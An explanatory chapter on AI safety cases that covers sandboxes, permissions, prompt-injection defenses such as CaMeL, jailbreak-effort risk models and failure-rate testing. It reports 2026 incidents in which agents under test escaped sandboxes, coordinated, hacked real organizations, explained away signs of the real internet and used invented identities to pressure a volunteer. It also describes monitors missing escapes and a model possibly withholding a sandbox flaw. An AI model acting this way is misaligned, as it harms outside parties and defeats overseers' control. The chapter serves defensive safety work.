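A developer who can no longer argue that an agent lacks dangerous skills can still limit what the agent can reach. A sandbox is a computing environment built to limit what a program inside it can reach. Permissions are the actions the program may take there, such as reading a file or sending an email. If the agent is the source of the disturbance, both kinds of limit shrink the uncertainty set, because only the actions that get through can affect anything outside. This is what Shimi means by enforcing a bound, and it requires no assumption about the agent's goals.

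### What a sandbox limits

| Resource | Example of a limit | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one project folder, write to one scratch folder | Misuse anything the project folder contains |
| Networks | Connect to two named servers | Get those servers to do anything they do on request |
| Credentials (passwords and keys) | A key that reads a database, cannot change it and expires in an hour | Copy the whole database within the hour |
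| Computing time | Eight hours on four processors | Any harm that takes less than eight hours |
| Outgoing data | 100 kilobytes per second in total | Send short messages, including secrets |

All these limits are definite enough for an observer to recognize a breach. A connection to a third server, for example, would break the network limit in the table. This is an advantage over a ceiling on capability, which evaluators can only infer from failed attempts. But the limits only restrict what an agent can reach, and it could still do harm within them. A safety case therefore has to work through the last column and show that the harms still possible there are tolerable.

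### A cap on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest to turn into a number. Suppose an agent works in a data center that stores the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model) in a file of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. All outgoing traffic passes through a device that forwards at most 100 kilobytes per second. If S is the size of the file and r is the cap, sending the file takes at least

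S / r = 10^12 / 10^5 = 10^7 seconds

which is about 116 days. A more intelligent agent can't send it any faster, as long as the device is out of its reach.

The theft fails if r × T is less than S, where T is the time the staff take to notice and stop it. If they take a week, about 60 gigabytes get out, or 6% of the file. The agent might compress the file first, but would have to shrink it more than 16-fold to finish within the week. That looks like a comfortable margin, although a much smaller model trained to imitate the original might keep a good part of its value.

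The cap has to apply to all traffic together. If each agent had its own allowance of 100 kilobytes per second, 1,200 agents sending different pieces could move the whole file in 2 hours and 19 minutes. With 10,000 agents it would take under 17 minutes.

A cap on upload speed also protects only large amounts of data. At 100 kilobytes per second, an agent can send a 20-byte password, or an equally short command to another machine, in a fifth of a millisecond. To bound harms of this kind, the safety case needs a limit on where the agent can send data, whatever the speed.

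### The boundary as designed and as configured

The figure of 116 days applies to the boundary as designed. The configured boundary is what the machines enforce after people have installed them, chosen their settings and made exceptions. If somebody leaves a second, uncapped connection open, the file can get out through it in an afternoon, even though the cap on the first connection works as intended.

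Formal verification can greatly strengthen part of the designed boundary. It is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. For the software that separates a sandbox from the rest of the machine, the proof might show that no program inside can read or change memory outside its own region. This would cover every possible program, including any that a superhuman agent might write. Such proofs exist for small systems like seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, which a team in Australia verified in 2009. Most sandboxes rely on far larger systems that nobody has fully verified.

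Even a complete proof of this kind has four large gaps.

- Hardware: the proof assumes that the processor behaves as described. In 2018 researchers published flaws in common processors that let programs read memory across boundaries the software had enforced correctly.
- Configuration: an isolation layer that correctly enforces its settings will also enforce a setting that allows internet access.
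- People: someone with the right credentials can open the boundary, by mistake or because the agent talked them into it.
- Services allowed through: an agent usually needs something from outside, such as software packages, and the program that supplies it is not part of the proof.

Three sets of incidents in 2026 involved the last three gaps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they used this service to get onto the internet and to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face,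 a platform for sharing AI models.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days. A safety case that treated each agent as an isolated disturbance would have been badly wrong, because anything one agent discovered could help hundreds of others.

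The Stack reports that OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox's isolation layer with small virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system), while nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable service that crossed the perimeter. The stronger isolation did not protect that service.

OpenAI was slow to understand the early warning signs. The package service failed on July 4, and the company began treating it as a security incident the next day. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, and that by late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorized actions on the internet.

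### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In three incidents, involving six runs, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. All six runs took place in environments that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open.

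The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from the same partner's misconfigured environments.

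The failure rate of seven runs in 481 million is a poor guide to the future, because the seven share a single cause and the vast majority of the other transcripts did not come from a hacking exercise with an open connection. How often this happens next year depends mainly on how often somebody leaves a connection open. Neither company knew about this open connection until July, about six months after the earliest incident. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

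An agent's reach can also grow during a run. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it acquired during the run to get into the systems of a company it had not known existed. An agent that reaches one system may find credentials there for a second, and the second may hold credentials for a third. A safety case therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach through any such chain, which may be far more than its listed permissions include.

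Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Its view of the sandbox has changed less. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. This is good evidence that the sandbox would have worked as designed, and equally good evidence against assuming that a sandbox has been configured as designed.

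### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

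The sandbox worked as AISI had designed it, and no agent tried to break out. The problem was that AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, which gave them much wider access than that purpose required. A list of approved download sites might have worked almost as well. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. Permissions therefore need an expiry date, much as capability tests do.

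AISI noticed the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff then ended every run within an hour. With open internet access, the delay between the first harmful action and the first alert mattered much more than the time staff took to end the runs.

Impossible tasks may have contributed to several of these cases. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit, and Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution. If this factor is as important as it looks, giving agents an acceptable way to give up would reduce attempts to cross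 a boundary, but a disturbance bound shouldn't depend on that reduction.

### What held, and what the companies changed

Anthropic's own sandboxes did better than its partner's. In August, the company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox software to reach something outside. Models exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these exploits compromised outside systems.

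This is some of the better evidence that a sandbox can contain current models, but automated monitors did the searching, and Anthropic's first automated review of its cybersecurity tests had missed an incident. When the company later tried monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Most of the runs were also presumably ordinary tests, in which the model had no particular reason to attack the sandbox. A record of models failing to escape while trying hard would be stronger evidence.

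Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and suspect) that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must verify the configuration before every evaluation, and let the model look for a way out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants to phrase limits in prompts as instructions. In the four incidents, it had falsely told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and had never instructed them not to use it.

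OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described the company's repairs, which included stronger isolation and a network design in which no single compromise should be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On September 20, an agent working on a search task still got out, sending questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up internet addresses. Kahn reports that OpenAI attributed this to a gap in its network restrictions.

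The harm seems to have been slight, but the response was slow. Monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Yet the agent ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Either this alert did not count as top priority or the rule did not work. In 2.5 hours, an agent could send 900 megabytes through the capped connection in the earlier example, which is less than a thousandth of the model's weights but enough to hold a great many passwords.

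OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could repair these flaws, and it is much better to learn of them through such tests, but current models were still able to find them in hardened boundaries.

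OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the fullest account of the resulting system. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, behind three layers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors everything these models produce and automatically stops the work if one of them reaches the internet. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control fails, the output also stops.

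These are real improvements, and a safety case can use a figure like the 35 seconds. But that figure counts only the time after the order to stop, not the time taken to detect the problem. If detection takes 15 minutes, as it may have in September, the agent has more than 15 minutes in total, and detection takes up nearly all of it.

### Why the agent's skill matters

Relying on a sandbox requires no assumption about the agent's goals, but it does require an assumption about the agent's skill unless somebody has proved the sandbox free of flaws. Any large piece of software probably contains undiscovered flaws, so a sandbox that contains this year's model may fail to contain next year's, even if its settings stay the same. A safety case that relies on an unverified sandbox therefore also relies on a capability ceiling for finding and exploiting flaws, which is difficult to measure.

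The number of attempts also matters, because a flaw that one run in 10,000 would find is almost certain to turn up in 141,000 runs. Developers train and test models over an enormous number of runs, and the Hugging Face agents showed that one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

Additional layers help less when a shared service can bypass them all. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the agent can get through all three is one in 1,000. Adding a 2% chance that a shared service bypasses every layer raises the total to about 2.1%, roughly 20 times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared service, so a fourth layer would barely reduce it. The developer would do better to look for such services, and OpenAI's decision to remove potentially vulnerable ones from its research environment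 probably reduced the risk more than another layer would have.

Defenders have an important advantage because they can use the same models to search for flaws first. They can also read the source code, take as long as they like and repair what they find. If their models are at least as skilled as the contained agent and search much harder, the agent should miss most of the flaws that remain. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and using them to find and repair flaws seems the most promising way to keep sandboxes secure as agents become more capable.

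The argument is weakest for a new model that is better at hacking than anything available to test its sandbox. The developer can ask the new model to attack its own sandbox, as Anthropic asks its partners to do, but a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report a flaw it found. Whether or not it is misaligned, the model might also miss a flaw during the test and find it many runs later. Having several different models search for flaws, and checking whether each finds ones that people planted, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

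### Useful agents need openings

A sandbox with no outside connections would be a very strong bound but nearly useless for most work. Training and testing come closest to this isolation, because the developer can copy whatever the model needs into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any training run of this kind continues, with a full safety case as a long-term aim. Training is a sensible place to start, since much of the safety argument there can rest on isolation.

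Sandboxing supports much less of the safety case once people use the model. OpenAI's employees try new models on real work before release, when the models can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk and says it then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Customers later connect released models to their own email, files and payment systems, where the developer doesn't control the boundary.

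Narrow permissions can still provide some of a sandbox's protection. An agent that arranges travel can have a card with a $500 limit, read-only access to a calendar, and the ability to draft emails that a person has to send. The card firmly limits what the agent can spend with it. The calendar permission prevents changes to the calendar but not leaks from it. The email restriction works only if the person reads the drafts, and they probably won't if the agent writes 200 a day.

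Permissions also sort actions by type, but harm often depends on content. An agent that is allowed to send email can send an invitation or a fraudulent message, and the mail server handles both the same way. A filter that judges each action in context can be more selective, but it needs a model of which actions are dangerous, and that model can be wrong. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument for each opening in the sandbox about what could pass through it. For a browser or an email account, that argument has to cover anything the agent might write to anyone who will read it.

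## Limits on inputs and conditions of use

The openings that let an agent's actions out of a sandbox also let text in, and any of that text may be a disturbance. Developers can bound this input by restricting the conditions in which the agent works, proving that small changes to an input don't change the agent's behavior, limiting what outside text can influence, or arguing that a successful attack would take more effort than attackers can put in.

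### Operating domains for cars and agents

Makers of automated cars specify an operating domain, the set of conditions their cars can handle, which typically covers types of road, speeds, weather and light. For example, a 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping at first allowed the system only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car checks such conditions with its sensors and maps. When it is about to leave the domain, it prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver has not responded after about ten seconds, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Engineers call such a safe stopped state a minimal risk condition.

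The safety argument then has to cover only the disturbances that can occur inside the domain. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that it must also show that the car reliably detects when it is leaving the domain. That depends on perception, which is hard to assure. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

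Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can thoroughly verify a simple guard, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake, but that it intervenes crudely and often. A guard that interprets the scene with machine learning can intervene earlier and more gently, but nobody can verify it to the same standard. They propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into very narrow "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. In slow traffic, the guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras that look farther ahead and reduce the car's speed. A detector recognizes the current micro-ODD and switches to the matching guard, which may be easy enough to do without AI.

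The idea transfers well to an agent whose work divides into routine tasks. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. One micro-ODD could cover invoices that are under $2,000, come from one of 40 known suppliers, and match an existing order. Ordinary software can check these conditions, and an equally simple guard can release payments only to the account already on file for that supplier. Another micro-ODD could cover scheduling meetings, with a guard that permits only calendar changes and, like the payment guard, doesn't need to interpret text.

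Restricting an agent to micro-ODDs makes it less general, since every task that fits none of them has to go to a person. The benefit also comes from this narrower scope. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function, whereas for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every function in every setting.

Bensalem and colleagues describe a broader domain with five parts and illustrate it with a robot that visits rooms to check whether people need water. The right-hand column below roughly outlines the same parts for the invoice agent.

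| Part of the domain | Care robot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout of the building, obstacles | Connected software and tools |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | File types it can read in full |
| Contextual | Time of day, who is in the room | Open accounting period, supplier status |
| Governance | Who may authorize a visit | Who may authorize a payment |
| Social | Privacy, restricted roles | Whose personal data it may see |

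A checking layer decides whether each part of the robot's plan lies inside the domain. If one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure, the layer blocks that visit. The layer also sets how independently the robot may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before the next check. A dim corridor is still inside the domain, but the speed limit there is lower. If conditions get bad enough, a person takes over or the robot enters a minimal risk condition.

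Ordinary software could check nearly everything in the invoice column, but nothing in that column concerns the wording of the invoices. A detector has to interpret text to recognize strange or manipulative wording, so it will probably be a language model too, and wording that misleads the agent may also mislead the detector. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive each day, 20 of them outside the domain, and the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. It then misses one out-of-domain document a day and raises about 29 false alarms. One miss a day may be tolerable if the 20 are accidents, but a 95% detection rate gives very little protection against an attacker who can keep sending variations until one gets through.

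Stopping is usually easier for an agent than for a car at speed, but it isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through rebooking a trip may have cancelled the old flight without booking the new one. The developer therefore has to define a minimal risk condition for each stage of a task. In this example, the agent could keep the old booking until the airline confirms the new one.

### Proofs that small changes make no difference

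Certified robustness limits how far a single input may change. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters a model's output. If f is a model that sorts inputs into classes, x is an input and r is the distance, a certificate for x establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x

Here r is the disturbance bound. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that certificates are sound but not complete. A certified output is stable, but failure to certify an output doesn't show that a harmful change exists. For text, researchers often measure distance by counting the words or characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

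*AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers, which a developer could use to label incoming emails as safe or suspect. The method runs the classifier on many copies of a text, deletes different words at random from each, and takes the majority label. A simplified version shows where the proof comes from. Suppose each word disappears with probability p, and the classifier gives the same label to a share μ of the copies. An attacker now replaces r words. With probability p^r, all the replacements disappear, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can therefore reduce the label's share by at most 1 − p^r, and the label keeps its majority if

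μ − (1 − p^r) > 1/2

If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.99, this holds for up to six replaced words. If p is 0.99, it holds for up to 66. The same limits apply to insertions and deletions. But at p = 0.99 the classifier has to recognize the right label from one word in a hundred, which is only realistic for long texts. *AdaptDel* therefore adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, and certifies more edits for longer texts.

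Certificates of this kind take a lot of computation because estimating μ reliably requires many runs of the model, usually around 2,000 for each input according to Zargarbashi and colleagues. An agent that reads 500 documents during a task would therefore need a million runs. They propose a check that needs one run, plus 50 to choose the label. In a test on photographs, it certified 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the full method. It needs fewer runs because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average. In expectation, at most 5% of future inputs will pass the check even though an attacker has changed their label. An attacker who can choose which documents to tamper with may be able to concentrate on that 5%.

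SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), applies a similar idea to language models that write answers. It runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. With ten copies that each resist the attack independently with probability 0.8, at least five resist 99.4% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, this falls to 37%, so the protection depends heavily on how easily random changes break the attack. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attack stops working once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack to survive k changes with a small probability, which developers estimate from test data. This assumption is more believable, but the certificate then depends on the accuracy of the estimate,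 and an attacker can look for prompts that survive more changes than those in the data.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "approve" with "reject" reverses an instruction with one edit, and an extra zero multiplies a payment by ten. A paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. A filter certified for six edits has to give both versions of the instruction the same label, even if only one is harmful, so a larger certified distance can make the filter worse. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related objection about machine perception, arguing that what matters is whether the system interprets its input accurately, and that a stable interpretation can still be wrong.

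If an attacker writes a whole web page, there is no original to measure the changes against. Certificates are better suited to cases where an attacker can make only a few changes to an originally trustworthy document.

### Limits on what outside text can influence

A developer can also leave the input text unrestricted and limit what it can change. According to *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this by treating language models as untrusted components inside a conventional secure system.

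CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. The planner writes a short program for the task, using the user's request and a description of the tools, and has no access to outside data. The reader processes emails, web pages and files, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

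Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice in the inbox if it is under $500, and otherwise to ask first. The planner writes a program with two branches. The invoice supplies the amount, so it determines which branch runs, but it can't add a third branch that forwards the user's files to a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee that untrusted data can select among the branches of the plan but cannot introduce new ones.

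In the control model, the disturbance can be any text, but the system can respond in only a few ways. The worst case in the example is a payment of just under $500 to an account the attacker chose, and a policy that permits payments only to known suppliers would rule that out too. These limits don't depend on the attacker's skill or on the model's ability to recognize manipulation, which is a large advantage over filters.

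Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined how much of the protection comes from planning first, using the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with planted attacks. In 97 of its 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the two-model design generally defeats it without further checks. Defeating the attack in the other 47 depends on the policies.

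The protection makes agents considerably less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks with five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The security policies were switched off, so these losses came from planning alone. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, and stronger models seem to do this better.

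Policies can reduce task completion even more. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, two models completed 67% and 71% of them with the policies off, but both completed only 37.5% with the policies on. Some tasks require the agent to act on outside information, which strict policies forbid. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full AgentDojo run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67%, so the reduction probably varies a lot with the models, the policies and how people connect the benchmark.

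In return for the lost usefulness, CaMeL limits the plan in a way that would hold even against attacks adapted to the target. A developer might reasonably question whether this is needed, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL in the security tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and large-scale red-teaming with adapted attacks has had some success against every leading model tested.

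The guarantee does not prevent outside text from corrupting the values inside an approved plan. For example, a summary may repeat a false claim or a planted instruction, and the user may act on it. Tallam and Miller warn of this, and add that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, even if somebody has tricked the user into typing it. They also expect large organizations to struggle to keep hundreds of policies consistent.

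Some tasks require the agent to follow outside text. If a user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, a forged payment request in that file comes from the same source as a genuine one, so a rule based on where data came from can only allow both or forbid both. Garby and colleagues observe that four independently built systems have nearly the same few failures, including this one, and conclude that these failures mark a limit of the approach itself.

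Other gaps come from the implementation. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's data tracking is incomplete, including a retry loop outside the tracked part, through which a secret could leak bit by bit. They built an alternative in which computer-checked proofs cover the program that calls the model. With its checks always on, it completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It stays useful partly because the planner can approve particular uses of outside data before seeing the data, and both successful attacks went through such an approval. The proofs are an improvement, but they don't establish that the planner was right to approve a use.

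Guaranteeing each agent separately does not guarantee the team. When one agent passes on a result that contains outside text, the next agent receives that text as part of its instructions, which its planner trusts. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every team arranged as a hierarchy has this flaw if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, which lowers usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average. *SPA* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which text that an agent saves during one request affects a later request.

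Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them. The adapted design uses about 1.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an unprotected agent, and manipulated screen contents still got past its additional checks.

All these designs bound the influence of outside text, which is only one source of disturbance. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program in response to a harmless request, and only the policies and tool permissions would then restrain it.

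### Attackers with limited resources

When the attacker is the user, the harmful text arrives through the channel that CaMeL trusts. Nobody can list all the prompts an attacker might try, but a developer may be able to estimate how much effort it takes to find one that succeeds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases its argument on this effort. Its example is an AI assistant that could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

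The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. It records how long each member takes, and adds time whenever a member's account would have been banned. This gives E(r), the time needed to get r requests answered.

To turn time into risk, experts estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage from a successful one, D. They also estimate how long people persist, as a distribution f(t), and the chance p(t) that an attempt of length t succeeds. The expected damage per year is

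R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the assistant's added risk. The safeguards affect R through p(t). If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests per month, a project that needs r requests takes r/Q months. With the safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) months.

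Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success causes $100 million of damage, and people work on each attempt for five months on average. Each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 1 point with an unguarded one. The expected damage is then $10 million a year without the assistant and $50 million with it, so the unguarded assistant adds $40 million. If evading the safeguards doubles the time every project takes, the expected damage falls to $25 million, of which the assistant adds $15 million. If evasion makes projects take five times as long, the assistant saves no time and adds no risk.

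This bound has some strengths. It has a unit, the developer measures it separately from the conclusion, and the people testing it are trying to break it. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more competent than typical novices, with comparable resources, generous pay for success and no shares in the company. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, though developers can choose conservative versions. They also call it a toy model with very uncertain parameters. The number of attempts, for example, comes from expert judgment, and the result is proportional to it.

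Security levels based on an attacker's budget are a simpler version of the same bound. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. These attackers range from an individual with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand people and up to $1 billion. A novice with $30,000 falls between the second level, which allows for $10,000, and the third, which allows for $1 million. A level is easier to state than an added risk because it requires no estimate of how many attackers exist or how much damage they would do. For the same reason, it does not measure the remaining risk from attackers above that level.

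Both approaches fail if attackers don't each have to work out for themselves how to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a simple procedure that makes any request work as if the safeguards were absent. Once somebody publishes one, E(r) falls to nearly zero for everyone. In the example, the added risk then rises from $15 million towards $40 million a year, even if the red team's measurements were correct when it made them.

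Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and to look for published jailbreaks, and they want the developer to fix any problem or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, novices' projects take a long time, so the risk passed the threshold only three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case. This reasoning makes the safety case depend on the developer's reaction time as well as the attackers' effort. It doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open question. An agent with access to email or payments can do such harm within minutes.

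Automated attacks cause a different problem because they change the cost of an hour of effort. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. If AI agents can do the same work for $5 an hour, it costs $10,000, well within the novice's budget, and a hundred agents working in parallel finish in 20 hours. A safety case based on human hours would still list the effort as a year. The red team should therefore use the best agents available to attackers and repeat its measurements as those agents improve. A budget in dollars accounts for automation better than a count of hours does, but it should be dated because the price of the same search will probably keep falling.

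## Failure rates measured by testing

A red team measures how much effort it takes to make an agent fail. Developers can also give the agent many ordinary tasks and count its failures. When the agent's own actions are the disturbance, this count gives a bound on how often harmful actions occur, but not on how harmful they are.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose an agent fails each task with an unknown probability p, and it completes n independent test tasks without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty accident:

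(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million tasks. A single failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 0.00047.

The calculation gives both numbers that Li and colleagues want from a guarantee, a failure rate and a degree of confidence in it. It also requires no theory of why the agent fails, which is an advantage when nobody understands the agent in detail.

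The limit assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 100 tasks 100 times each, they learn little about other tasks. As a sample of the tasks the agent might meet, the test is closer to 100 trials than 10,000, so the limit is closer to 0.03 than 0.0003. The limit also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit for 10,000 independent trials doubles from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

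### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of this method decades ago. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their interest began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

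*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also shows that if a tester starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about 50%. For the agent with 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is therefore about 50%, and the chance that the next million will be is about 1%.

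Two NASA researchers reached a similar conclusion in the same year and argued that using two separately written programs for the same job does not avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 runs, a rate testers can easily check. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together only once in 100 million runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may not be independent. To verify independence at this level, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the event they wanted to rule out. The same objection applies to an AI agent and an AI monitor built from similar models.

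Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, since a developer can run many copies at once. A million copies could complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. This would be expensive but not absurd, so testing time is less of an obstacle for agents than it was in 1993. Finding three billion hours of varied, realistic work and grading it correctly would be harder. The developer would also have to restart the testing whenever it changed the model enough to affect its behavior.

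### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what testers already believed about an agent's failure rate. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent fails once in ten million tasks and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%, because an agent with either rate would very probably pass them all. If the worse rate had been one in 1,000, the same trials would have cut its probability to about one in 200,000.

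Testing can rule out failure rates well above 1/n, but it barely helps to choose between rates well below it. Confidence in a very low rate must come almost entirely from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of such evidence, including the system's structure, its record of improvement and the quality of the engineering. They found that combining these sources lets engineers justify a lower failure rate, but not one as low as one failure in a billion hours.

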